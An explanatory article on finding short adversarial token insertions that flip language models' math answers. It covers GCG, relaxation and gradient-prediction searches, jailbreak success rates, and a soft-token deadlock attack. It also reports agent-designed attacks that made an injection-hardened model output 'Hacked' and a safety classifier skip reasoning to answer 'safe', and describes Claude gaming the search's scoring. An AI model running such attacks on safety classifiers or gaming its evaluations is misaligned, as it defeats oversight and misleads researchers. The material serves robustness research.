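# Short adversarial token sequences that change language models' answers to math problems

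## What does it mean to steer a math answer with a few tokens?

Adversarial tokens are short pieces of text that a search program selects because adding them to a language model's input changes the output the way an attacker wants. When the input is a math problem, the added tokens leave the original wording intact, so the correct answer stays the same. The attack succeeds if the model gets a problem wrong that it previously solved or, under a stricter standard, if it gives a particular wrong number that the attacker picked in advance. Researchers use such attacks to test security and to find out what a model's correct answers depend on.

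### From prompt to graded answer

A language model reads and writes tokens: units of text, often a word or part of a word, that come from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_v$ for every entry $v$ in the vocabulary, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/T}}$$

The software adds one token to the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and this repeats until the reply ends. The temperature $T$ controls how likely the software is to pick a token other than the top-scoring one. As $T$ approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, and always picking that token is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, the software draws tokens at random (sampled decoding), so the same prompt can yield different solutions with different answers.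 In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) generated one answer per problem at temperature 0, and 100 guesses per problem at 0.7 to see how many problems the model could solve at least once. An attack is simpler to test under greedy decoding, since one run with the inserted tokens and one without usually show whether the tokens changed the answer. Under sampling, a right answer can turn wrong between runs even when nothing is inserted.

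After its initial training, a model only continues text, so it may follow a math problem with another math problem. Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses, makes it answer the problem. Input to the tuned model normally follows a chat template, a fixed set of markers that the software wraps around each message to show where the user's turn begins and the reply should start. An attacker who controls only the user's message can add tokens before or after the problem but cannot change the markers. Some evaluations omit the template, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) did for 1,000 GSM8K questions, so two results for the same model and question can come from different input sequences.

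Most math evaluations ask for a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), by Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, uses a typical system prompt: "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}." Writing these steps helps the model answer correctly. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer directly, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The steps also separate the inserted tokens from the answer they are meant to change. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet at a low effort setting used 755 and 1,627 output tokens on two competition problems, though the visible reply was only a short final claim.

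A program then has to find the final answer and compare it with the reference, and methods vary. The rule in *Emergent retokenization symmetry* takes the last number in the reply and requires an exact match. If a correct solution ends "she needs 12 boxes, which leaves 3 spare", the program reads 3 and marks it wrong. An insertion that only made the model add such a remark would therefore count as a successful attack. The parser in *The Price of Thinking* accepts only the last explicit answer line and never falls back to an earlier one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) converts LaTeX answers to a standard form, but its rule still misses some equivalent expressions. MathArena, a public platform for testing models on mathematics, uses additional checks. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), its parser prompts the model to restate a badly formatted answer, a second language model checks the grade,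 and people review the disagreements, which arise for fewer than 1% of answers.

Golikov and colleagues count replies that hit the length limit as wrong, as does the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), while *Auditing the Judge* drops them along with other replies it cannot grade (1,682 of 63,876 records in all). The suffixes in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) are designed to lengthen the reasoning, not to produce a particular answer. Such a suffix could push a reply past the limit and be counted as changing the answer even though the model never stated a different number. An experiment on changed answers should therefore count wrong numbers and missing numbers separately.

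### GSM8K, MATH and AIME

GSM8K is the easiest of the three usual benchmarks. Cobbe and colleagues hired people to write its 8,500 word problems, which each take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. The test split has 1,319 problems, and *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) uses all of them. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K's problems contain serious errors. But in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found that label errors in popular benchmarks can hide real failures, and that the leading models of the time still missed some elementary word problems after the errors were cleaned up. Wrong labels probably do less harm in an attack experiment that starts from correctly answered problems, because a model that correctly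 solves a mislabelled problem won't match the label, and the problem will be excluded.

MATH is a dataset of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The researchers also gave university students an hour to solve 20 of the problems by hand. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Many experiments use only MATH-500, a subset from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which kept 500 test problems, chosen uniformly at random, for evaluation and moved the other 4,500 into its training data.

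The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for students who did well in earlier rounds. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) gives them three hours to answer 15 questions, and each answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Hendrycks and colleagues place AIME problems at level 5, the top of their difficulty scale. A benchmark for a given year usually combines two exams, 30 problems in all, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

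In 2021 the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored 6.9% on MATH. The strongest models now score close to the maximum on all three benchmarks. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports 97% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on AIME 2026 and calls contests of this type saturated, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 97.7% for Beam, 97.1% for Inkling and 99.2% for GLM 5.2. The evidence for MATH-500 is less direct. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as near its ceiling and finds no reported score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, but cautions that developers may omit a benchmark for reasons other than saturation. Golikov and colleagues count GSM8K among the benchmarks that the best models have nearly saturated.

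Small models take little compute to attack repeatedly, but they are much less accurate on harder problems. Across the three in *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), average output accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.2% on problems with one or two steps to 66.7% on those with seven or more. On MATH, it fell from 67.1% at level 1 to 17.9% at level 5. An experiment that tests which correct answers an insertion can break will therefore use nearly every problem for a strong model but mostly easy ones for a weak model, so two models' results on MATH may describe rather different sets of problems.

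With older contests, a model may also remember the answer. In *The Price of Thinking*, Sonnet answered two AIME 2025 problems in about 10 output tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning, while the problems in the same positions in the 2026 set took 755 and 1,627 tokens. If an insertion fails to change a remembered answer, that is only weak evidence that the model's reasoning is robust.

### The choices that define an attack

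An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific one, such as 42 when the correct answer is 17. Targeted attacks are harder, but they are better evidence of control because few of the many ways to disrupt a calculation lead to the chosen answer.

The attacker also decides how many problems one insertion has to serve. Tokens optimised for a single problem can exploit anything peculiar to it. A universal trigger is one fixed insertion meant to work on many problems, and Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, write the search for it as

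$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\tilde y, f(t_{adv}; t)\big)\right]$$

Here $t$ is an input from the collection $\mathcal{T}$, $t_{adv}$ the inserted tokens, $f$ the model, $\tilde y$ the output the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that is small when the model is likely to produce that output. The expectation averages over inputs; without it, the formula describes an attack on one input. A universal trigger takes more work to find, but anyone can then paste it in without running a search or accessing the model's internals.

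Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model during the search. With the model's weights (white-box access), the attacker can compute gradients, which estimate how the loss would change with a different token in each position. An attacker who sees only outputs (black-box access) can only submit candidates and check the results. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Math Word Problem Solvers* (Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) used black-box attacks on specialised solvers that turned a word problem into an equation. The attacks moved the question to the front of the problem, or paraphrased its sentences until the solver produced a wrong equation. Accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points on average.

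Their attack edited the question, which can turn it into a different problem, a risk that inserting tokens mostly avoids. Human judges found that only about 86% of the rewrites led to the same equation, and Kumar and colleagues removed failing examples by hand. *VarBench* (2024) replaced the numbers in GSM8K questions, which changes the correct answer too and can make the arithmetic harder, as when a 40% discount becomes 59%. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* keeps the numbers and the answer but scrambles the text of AIME problems by 13 fixed rules, such as reversing the word order, and gives the model the rule. Accuracy fell by 3% on average for GPT-5.4 and by 53% for the open-weight Nemotron-7B. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, largely because the model refused to process the scrambled prompts, which is not a mathematical error. Nobody searched for the scrambling that hurts each model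 most, so these figures show how well the models tolerate strange formatting, but not how far an optimised attack could lower their accuracy.

An insertion leaves every original word in place, so the correct answer stays the same as long as the added text is irrelevant to the problem. Gibberish and the remark about cats that made the CatAttack method known are both irrelevant in this sense, but an inserted phrase that contains a quantity might change the correct answer.

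### Counting changed answers

The clean answer is the final answer a model gives without the inserted tokens. Suppose a model's clean answers are right on 160 of 200 problems. With the tokens inserted, the model gets 24 of those 160 wrong, and on 6 of the 24 it gives the number the attacker chose. It also gets 8 of the other 40 problems right.

| | Right with insertion | Wrong with insertion | Total |
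|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answer right | 136 | 24 (6 with the chosen number) | 160 |
| Clean answer wrong | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

The flip rate is the share of correctly answered problems that the model gets wrong once the tokens are added, here 24 of 160, or 15%. The targeted success rate is the share of those same 160 problems where the answer changes to the attacker's chosen number, here 6, or 3.75%. Accuracy falls from 80% (160 of 200) to 72% (144 of 200).

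The 8-point drop understates how many correct answers were lost, because the 8 recoveries offset a third of the 24 flips. With $F$ flips, $R$ recoveries and $N$ problems, accuracy changes by $(R-F)/N$, which reflects only the difference between the two counts. The same fall from 80% to 72% could come from 16 flips and no recoveries, a flip rate of 10%, or from 56 flips and the recovery of all 40 wrong answers, a flip rate of 35%. With 24 flips and 24 recoveries, accuracy would not change. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of the result on each problem before and after. *VarBench* kept this kind of record and counted 428 questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly in the original but wrongly with new numbers, and 180 for GPT-4o.

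Neither rate counts a change from one wrong answer to another, which may have happened on any of the 32 problems in the lower middle cell. The targeted rate also depends on how the attacker picks the target number, because a number the model tends to reach by mistake, say by skipping the last step, is an easier target than an arbitrary integer. On AIME, a strong model may start with 29 of 30 problems right, so a single flip gives a flip rate of 3.4%.

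### Origins of the method

The method is older than chat models. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues used gradients to search for short triggers that would work at the front of any input. One word cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 46%, three words cut it to 29.1%, and ten words to 13%. On a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, a single word made the model label 99.43% of the true entailments as contradictions. Other triggers drew racist text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and one found on the 117-million-parameter version also worked on the 345-million-parameter version. The GPT-2 search aimed for any text with similar content, because Wallace and colleagues thought it impossible to force one exact output whatever the user had typed. Zou and colleagues brought gradient searches to chat models in 2023 with Greedy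 Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes as repeated single-token substitutions in a suffix. Trying every suffix is infeasible because ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow $10^{50}$ combinations.

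## How does a search find the tokens?

A search needs a score to compare possible insertions. Most searches use the probability that the model gives to an output the attacker picked in advance, because this probability changes slightly with every token. Whether the final answer changed is a poor score because almost every candidate leaves the answer the same, which doesn't help the search choose what to try next.

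### The token-forcing loss

Let $q$ be the problem with its chat template, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_L)$ the $L$ inserted tokens, and $t = (t_1, \dots, t_H)$ the target, meaning the output the attacker wants. The token-forcing loss is the negative log-probability of the target:

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p(t_h \mid q, a, t_1, \dots, t_{h-1})$$

The search looks for the $L$ tokens that minimize this loss. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents design new attack algorithms to compete with 33 published ones, uses the same loss for all the algorithms.

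Computing the loss takes one forward pass, a single run of the model over a fixed text. The program feeds in the problem, the insertion and the target together and reads off the probability of each target token given everything before it. If a three-token target has probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 3.10. If a swap in the insertion raises the middle probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 1.71. This drop is a reason to keep the swap, even if the model still gives its old answer. Once the loss is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, every target token must have a probability above one half, so greedy decoding will reproduce the target exactly. Higher losses can succeed too, since each target token only has to be more probable than any alternative at its position.

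For a math problem, the target might be the sentence "The answer is 42." The formula puts that sentence at the start of the reply, but a model that reasons first reaches its answer hundreds of tokens later. An untargeted attack can instead minimize the probability of the correct answer.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even $L = 5$ allows $10^{25}$ insertions, far too many to try. Testing every single-token change to one five-token sequence takes about 500,000 forward passes, so a practical search needs a way to predict which changes are worth testing.

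### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

GCG makes that guess with calculus. It starts from a placeholder, often a row of exclamation marks, and repeats four steps:

1. **Gradient.** A token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list of 100,000 zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. The model multiplies this vector by its embedding table to get the token's embedding, the list of numbers it actually computes with. One forward and one backward pass give the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry of every one-hot vector, which amounts to a score for each token in each position.
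2. **Shortlist.** In each position, the program keeps the $k$ tokens whose scores predict the largest fall in the loss. With $k = 256$ and $L = 5$, the shortlist has 1,280 swaps, about a quarter of one per cent of the 500,000 possible ones.
3. **Exact test.** The program draws a random batch of swaps from the shortlist, 512 in the standard settings, and runs the model on each resulting sequence to get its true loss.
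4. **Update.** The swap with the lowest true loss becomes part of the sequence, and the cycle starts again.

The scores rest on a first-order approximation, which *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* sets out. If token $v$ replaces token $w$ in position $r$, the loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta \approx g_r \cdot (e_v - e_w)$$

Here $e_v$ and $e_w$ are the embeddings of the two tokens, and $g_r$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding in position $r$. The right-hand side multiplies the slope of the loss by the distance moved. This approximation works for small moves, but a token swap is never small, because the search has to jump from one embedding to another, and the loss may curve sharply along the way. Suppose the current loss is 3.1 and the gradient predicts that swap A will lower it by 2.0 and swap B by 0.8. The forward passes may then show that A raises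 the loss to 3.4 while B lowers it to 2.6, so GCG takes B. A bad prediction wastes one test, but it harms the search only if it keeps a good swap off the shortlist.

Those tests account for nearly all the computation. The standard 500 steps require 256,000 exact evaluations. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the search took an average of 20.6 minutes per prompt on Llama-2-7B and 3.0 minutes on Vicuna-7B, using a single A100 graphics processor. The search on Vicuna was shorter because it usually succeeded early and stopped. These searches were for jailbreaks, which make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, but the time per step depends on the length of the text, not its subject.

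Searching for a universal trigger multiplies the computation because the program has to score each swap on every problem. With 512 swaps and 20 problems, each step takes 10,240 forward passes.

GCG can also get stuck because it changes one token at a time. Two new tokens may lower the loss together even though either one alone raises it, and reaching that pair through single swaps means first accepting a worse sequence. GCG can sometimes escape because it accepts the best swap in the batch even when every swap tested is worse than the current sequence. Running the search again from other starting tokens is more reliable.

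### Searching without gradients

Random search skips the first two steps. The program changes one or more tokens at random, measures the loss, and keeps the change if the loss fell. Evolutionary search works on a population of sequences. It scores them all, discards the worst, and makes new ones by combining parts of the rest and changing a few tokens at random.

Neither method needs the model's weights. An attacker who can see the probabilities of output tokens can compute the loss from them, and one who sees only text can use a cruder score, such as how often the model's final answer is wrong over several runs. This score has no useful gradient, but it directly measures whether a math attack works. Each test requires the model to generate a complete solution, whereas computing the token-forcing loss takes one forward pass.

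Random proposals are also wasteful. Suppose 50 of the 500,000 single-token swaps would lower the loss, and 20 of those 50 are on GCG's shortlist of 1,280. A swap picked at random from all 500,000 would then lower the loss once in 10,000 tries on average, compared with once in 64 for a swap picked at random from the shortlist.

*Claudini* measured the difference on a deliberately hard task. Using the same amount of computation, each algorithm had to find 15 tokens that make a model output ten randomly drawn tokens, with nothing else in the prompt. Averaged over five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, GCG reached a loss of 4.43, while the four gradient-free methods ended between 10.5 and 15.7. These losses appear to be averages per target token, although the formula is a sum. Spreading probability evenly over 100,000 tokens gives a loss of $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$ per token, or about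 115 summed over ten tokens. If they are averages, the gradient-free methods had barely begun to make the target more likely when they reached the computation limit.

*Claudini* acknowledges that the comparison is harsh on them, because the researchers removed the extra help that some methods normally use in order to test the bare algorithms. One random search originally used an elaborate prompt template, starting sequences prepared for each model, and an objective that covered only the first token of the reply. A math answer is also a much easier target than ten random tokens, since it takes only a few tokens and numbers are already likely at that point.

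On jailbreaks, the gap varies with the model. Hu and colleagues reproduce results for AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves readable prompts. It succeeded on 0.5% of requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 34.5% for GCG, but on 97.3% of requests to Zephyr-7B, compared with 90.5% for GCG. Almost any search can succeed on a weakly defended model, so a high success rate on one is little evidence that the algorithm is good.

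### Starting from mixtures of tokens

Continuous relaxation follows the gradient directly, whereas GCG uses it only to rank swaps. Each position starts as a mixture of the whole vocabulary, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, say 0.7 of "cat", 0.2 of "seven" and a little of everything else. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, which it can process like any other vector. Because the weights can change in small steps, ordinary gradient descent can adjust every position at once. The search must still end with a single token in each position, because a user can't type a mixture.

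Hu and colleagues force the mixtures to become purer as the attack improves. After each gradient step, their method, Adaptive Dense-to-Sparse Constrained Optimization (ADC), keeps only the $S$ largest weights in each position, sets the rest to zero and rescales, where

$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens the model still gets wrong})$$

With 12 target tokens wrong, $S$ is about 163,000, which is larger than the vocabulary size, so the rule has no effect. With five wrong, each position keeps about 148 tokens, with two wrong about seven, and with none wrong exactly one. When $S$ is not a whole number, the program randomly chooses which positions keep an extra token. For example, at $S = 1.2$ with 20 positions, four keep two tokens and the other sixteen keep one. At every step the program also rounds each position to the token with the most weight and checks whether the resulting text already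 works.

The schedule strongly affected the success rate. On Llama-2-7B, the attack succeeded on 96.2% of requests with the adaptive rule, compared with 29.0%, 62.3% and 0% with fixed limits of one, two and three tokens per position. Success also depended on momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Without it, the success rate on Llama-2-7B fell to 4.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that the slope at a single point is unreliable once most weights are zero, so the search needs to average over many past steps.

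In the test of ADC most relevant to targeted math attacks, the attack had to make a model reproduce each of 574 given strings word for word, much as a targeted attack has to produce one particular number. ADC alone succeeded more often than GCG on Vicuna (99.0% against 90.6%) and Zephyr (92.9% against 52.4%), but less often on Llama-2 (32.6% against 41.3%). A hybrid that runs ADC first and then 100 steps of GCG reached 75.4% on Llama-2 and at least 98% on the other two models, with two-thirds of GCG's maximum computation. ADC's token mixtures evidently find a good region quickly, and GCG's exact single-token tests are better at the final adjustments.

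Exponentiated gradient descent changes the update itself. In Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, the program multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on its gradient:

$$x_{n+1} = \frac{x_n \odot \exp(-\eta \nabla F(x_n))}{z_n}$$

Here $x_n$ holds the weights for one position after $n$ steps, $F$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $z_n$ is the normalizing sum that makes the weights total 1. No weight can become negative under this update. For example, if three tokens have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and gradients 1, 0 and −1, then with $\eta = 1$ the new weights are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The third token goes from the smallest weight to the largest in one step.

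When weights are updated by multiplication, a weight close to zero needs many steps to recover. Hu and colleagues avoided the softmax function, another common way of handling the weights, for a similar reason. Biswas and colleagues counter the problem with an entropy term that rewards spread-out weights, and add a second term that pulls the mixture towards single tokens. They also record the rounded sequence after every step and return the best one found, so the final mixture need not be good. Their convergence proof covers smooth models and small steps, but not the version with the Adam optimiser that they recommend in practice. The proof also concerns the loss of the mixture, and a mixture with a low loss may still round to useless text.

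### Why rounding loses the effect

Rounding fails most clearly for soft tokens, which are embedding vectors that the search optimises without requiring them to be mixtures of real tokens. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a single soft token to keep a model reasoning forever. Placing it before a problem made the model more likely to write words such as "Wait" and "But" after each finished sentence. With the token, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model reached the 4,000-token limit on all of the first 50 GSM8K problems, compared with 2% of them without it.

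They then replaced the soft token $v$ with the vocabulary token whose embedding $g(t)$ lay nearest:

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t} \lVert v - g(t) \rVert_2$$

The attack stopped working, and the loss went back to roughly where it had been before training. Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason in three experiments:

- They trained two soft tokens separately and measured the loss along the straight line between them. It stayed low close to either end, so small displacements did no harm. After rounding, the loss was high along the whole line, including at both ends.
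- They added random noise to the soft token during training, to make it tolerate larger displacements. Training still succeeded with noise ten times the typical spread of the numbers in the embedding table, but rounding destroyed the effect as before.
- They rounded every 300 steps and resumed training from the rounded token. The loss recovered each time and jumped again at the next rounding, and the jumps did not shrink.

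Other distance measures didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the nearest real token is further away than the soft token can be moved and still work. Nothing keeps unconstrained optimisation near the vocabulary, so it may settle in a region that contains no tokens. Direction probably matters as well as distance, since a vector can still work after large random noise is added, but fail when it is moved towards one particular word.

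Hu and colleagues describe the same problem for mixtures. If the heaviest token in a position has a weight of 0.4, rounding replaces 60% of the model's input at that position. ADC avoids this by shrinking the mixture while the optimiser can still repair the damage. The rounding every 300 steps also let the optimiser repair the damage, but the soft token could drift away again after each rounding.

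The deadlock experiment used only one position, so it is also possible that no single token has the desired effect, in which case no rounding method could have found one. Checking this by trying every token in the vocabulary would take little compute, whereas trying every combination of five tokens would take far more.

Zhang and colleagues eventually gave up on rounding and overwrote the model's embedding of an unusual string of exclamation marks with the soft token. All four models they tested then ran to the token limit on every problem. This is an effective way to sabotage a model before distributing it, but we can learn little from it about what a user can do to an unmodified model by typing.

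### Predicted gradients and machine-designed searches

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* speeds up GCG by removing the backward pass. A linear formula estimates the gradient from the model's internal state at layer 18, which the forward pass computes anyway. The researchers fitted the formula to 16,640 examples, made by running ordinary GCG on 80 prompts and altering the sequences it produced along the way. Steps 2 to 4 stay the same, so a poor estimate can only make the shortlist worse.

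Attacks using estimated gradients succeeded about as often as those using true gradients. On the HarmBench set of jailbreak requests, the faster version succeeded on 50.9% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, against 49.4% with true gradients, and on 19.4% against 17.2% for Llama-2-7B. It processed 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second and produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second wherever the attacks worked at all. The paper's headline gain of 532% is for attacks on embeddings, which users cannot type. The result also supports GCG's split between ranking swaps and testing them, since an approximate ranking is enough as long as exact tests follow.

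It is less clear whether the speed-up would carry over to math answers. Every prompt in the experiment had the same target, the opening words of a compliant reply. A targeted math attack needs a different number for each problem, and the researchers do not claim that their formula works when the target changes. They also have to refit it for each model and objective, which is worthwhile only if they run many attacks.

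*Claudini* leaves the design of the algorithm to an AI agent. In the main experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the code and results of the 33 published attacks. It wrote a new variant, ran it on a graphics processor and read the resulting loss, then repeated this about 100 times. The mean losses below are for the task of forcing ten random tokens, on targets the agent had never seen. "Tuned" means the researchers spent 100 trials adjusting a method's settings on Qwen-2.5-7B.

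| Search | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG (a 2024 variant), tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
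| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The agent's method has clearly the lowest mean, and it did well on Llama-3-8B, which was not used to develop it. But ordinary GCG beats it on Llama-2-7B, and untuned ADC beats it on Gemma-2-2B. These rankings are also unstable. Tuning ADC improved its results on the model used for tuning but made them much worse on the other four. An experiment that attacks one model with one algorithm may therefore find few changed answers only because that algorithm works poorly on that model.

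Version 82 merges two variants of ADC and adds a known trick for rescaling gradients inside the model, so it contains no new principle. The agent also depended heavily on the library. With only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with all 33 methods in the library. Most of its original ideas were ways to get a stuck search moving again, such as replacing a few tokens at random when the loss had stopped falling.

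The gains held up on more practical tasks. One was to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text, output the word "Hacked". The best agent-designed methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method. In a separate run, Claude designed searches against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons about whether a message is safe and then gives a verdict. The goal was to make the model skip its reasoning and answer "safe" immediately. The success rate on 40 new queries rose from 48% with the best existing attack to 80% with Claude's searches.

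In *Claudini*, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could start the search with the target copied into the insertion. This cut the loss on new targets to 0.04, the lowest of any method, because models readily repeat what they have just read. *Claudini* excluded the trick as a shortcut. A search for tokens that make a model answer 42 can find the same solution and insert "42", or words that amount to an instruction to say it. Such an attack changes the answer, but it shows that the model follows hints, not that irrelevant text throws it off. Banning digits and number words from the search would separate the two weaknesses.

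Late in the first safeguard run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring. It lengthened the insertion beyond the limit, tried different random seeds until some scored well, and started each search from the previous winner. These changes sharply reduced the loss on the training query but didn't help on new ones. Human researchers can give a favourite method the same advantages without noticing, so a fair comparison between searches needs a fixed insertion length, a fixed search budget and new problems.

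### What the found tokens look like

Optimised insertions usually look like meaningless strings of punctuation, word fragments, names and bits of code, because the loss measures the probability of the target given the insertion and has no term for how natural the insertion is. The search will choose a meaningless string with a loss of 1.19 over a readable phrase with a loss of 1.20. Readable sequences are also a tiny fraction of the $10^{25}$ candidates, and changing one token at a time tends to break any grammar the sequence had.

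*Demystifying Optimized Prompts in Language Models* (Melamed et al., 2025) found that optimized prompts consist mainly of punctuation and nouns that are rare in the training data. The rarity is partly to be expected from any search that doesn't favor common words, since most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare. Some of the punctuation may be left over from the exclamation marks that GCG often starts with. These tokens may still have unusually strong effects, but a fair test would compare them with tokens drawn at random from the same vocabulary.

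An attacker who wants readable text can add a penalty for unlikely insertions. COLD-Attack, one of the algorithms in *Claudini*'s library, does this with a fluency term, which in its original form is weighted ten times as heavily as the term for the target. The resulting sentences are more likely to be accepted by a reader or a filter, but the attacker has less control over the model's output.

Strange sequences can also fail because the search works on token numbers, whereas a user submits text, which the software splits into tokens again. If the search found "un" followed by "der", the software may read the typed word "under" as one token, and the model receives an input that nobody tested. An experiment therefore has to check that each insertion stays the same when converted to text and back before counting it as a success. *Claudini* screened its random targets for this problem but left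 the insertions unrestricted in that task, so some of the token sequences behind the losses in the table might change when typed.

### Where the tokens go

Most GCG attacks append the tokens to the end of the prompt. In most language models, each token's internal representation depends only on that token and the text before it. Appended tokens therefore can't change how the model represents a math problem, while tokens placed before the problem can affect the representation of every word in it. But the representations of appended tokens can depend on the problem's content, and these tokens come right before the reply.

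In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used GCG to optimise tokens for either the front or the end of 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4 judged the replies. Tokens at the front succeeded more often on Qwen2.5-7B (60% against 45%). Tokens at the end did better on the other four models. The gap was large on Mistral-7B (94% against 71%), but only one, five and eight points on the other three, which could be chance with 100 requests.

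They also moved finished tokens to the other end of the prompt without optimising them again. For Vicuna-7B, tokens optimised for the front worked on 83% of requests there, and on 99% when success at either end counted. Some increase was to be expected from a second attempt, but 16 points means that many sequences that had failed at the front worked at the end. The tokens' effect evidently did not depend on one exact location.

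Eddoubi and colleagues also measured attention, or how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. In successful attacks on Llama-2-7B, adversarial tokens placed at the end received much of the attention in the later layers. Attacks with the tokens at the front also worked, even though attention in most layers went mainly to the request itself. Inserted tokens can therefore change the output without receiving much attention while the model writes, possibly because they have already changed how it represents the words that follow them.

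These experiments concern refusals, which a model often settles in its first few words, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for math. Tokens can also go in the middle of a prompt. SlotGCG, another method in *Claudini*'s library, uses attention to choose where to insert them in the request. In a word problem, this keeps all the original words but may separate a number from the thing it counts, so a wrong answer could result from the sentence becoming hard to read. An experiment that tries only one position measures the model's robustness only at that position. A stronger test runs the search at both the start and the end of the prompt and reports the results separately.

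## How can a few prompt tokens change an answer that follows a long chain of reasoning?

The token-forcing loss is easy to compute when the target comes right after the prompt, but a model that reasons first may write different reasoning for every insertion tried during the search. The attacker will accept any reasoning that ends in the wrong number.

### A sum over every possible solution

Let $q$ be the question, $x$ the insertion, $r$ a complete reasoning text and $y$ the answer the attacker wants. The probability of that answer is

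$$p(y \mid q, x) = \sum_r p(r \mid q, x)\, p(y \mid q, x, r)$$

Each term is the probability that the model writes the reasoning $r$, multiplied by the probability that it then answers $y$. The sum covers every text the model might write. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1500}$ texts of exactly 300 tokens, which is too many to add up.

A simplified case has only two kinds of reasoning. Suppose a model reasons carefully with probability 0.9 and then gives the target answer 1% of the time. With probability 0.1 it reasons carelessly and then gives the target 60% of the time. The total is

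$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.069$$

Now suppose an insertion makes the two kinds equally likely:

$$0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.305$$

The insertion raises the target's probability from 6.9% to 30.5% by making careless solutions more common, without changing the arithmetic in either kind of solution. An insertion can also affect the final step, because the inserted tokens are still part of the input when the model writes its answer. If careful reasoning led to the target 27% of the time instead of 1%, the target's probability would be 30.3% even with the original mix of careful and careless solutions.

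Under greedy decoding, the model writes a single solution for each prompt, so the probability of the target answer is effectively 0 or 1. A tiny change in the token scores can flip that probability by reversing a close choice between two tokens early in the reasoning. But nearly all insertions leave it at 0, so the search needs an objective that changes more gradually.

### What a search can compute instead

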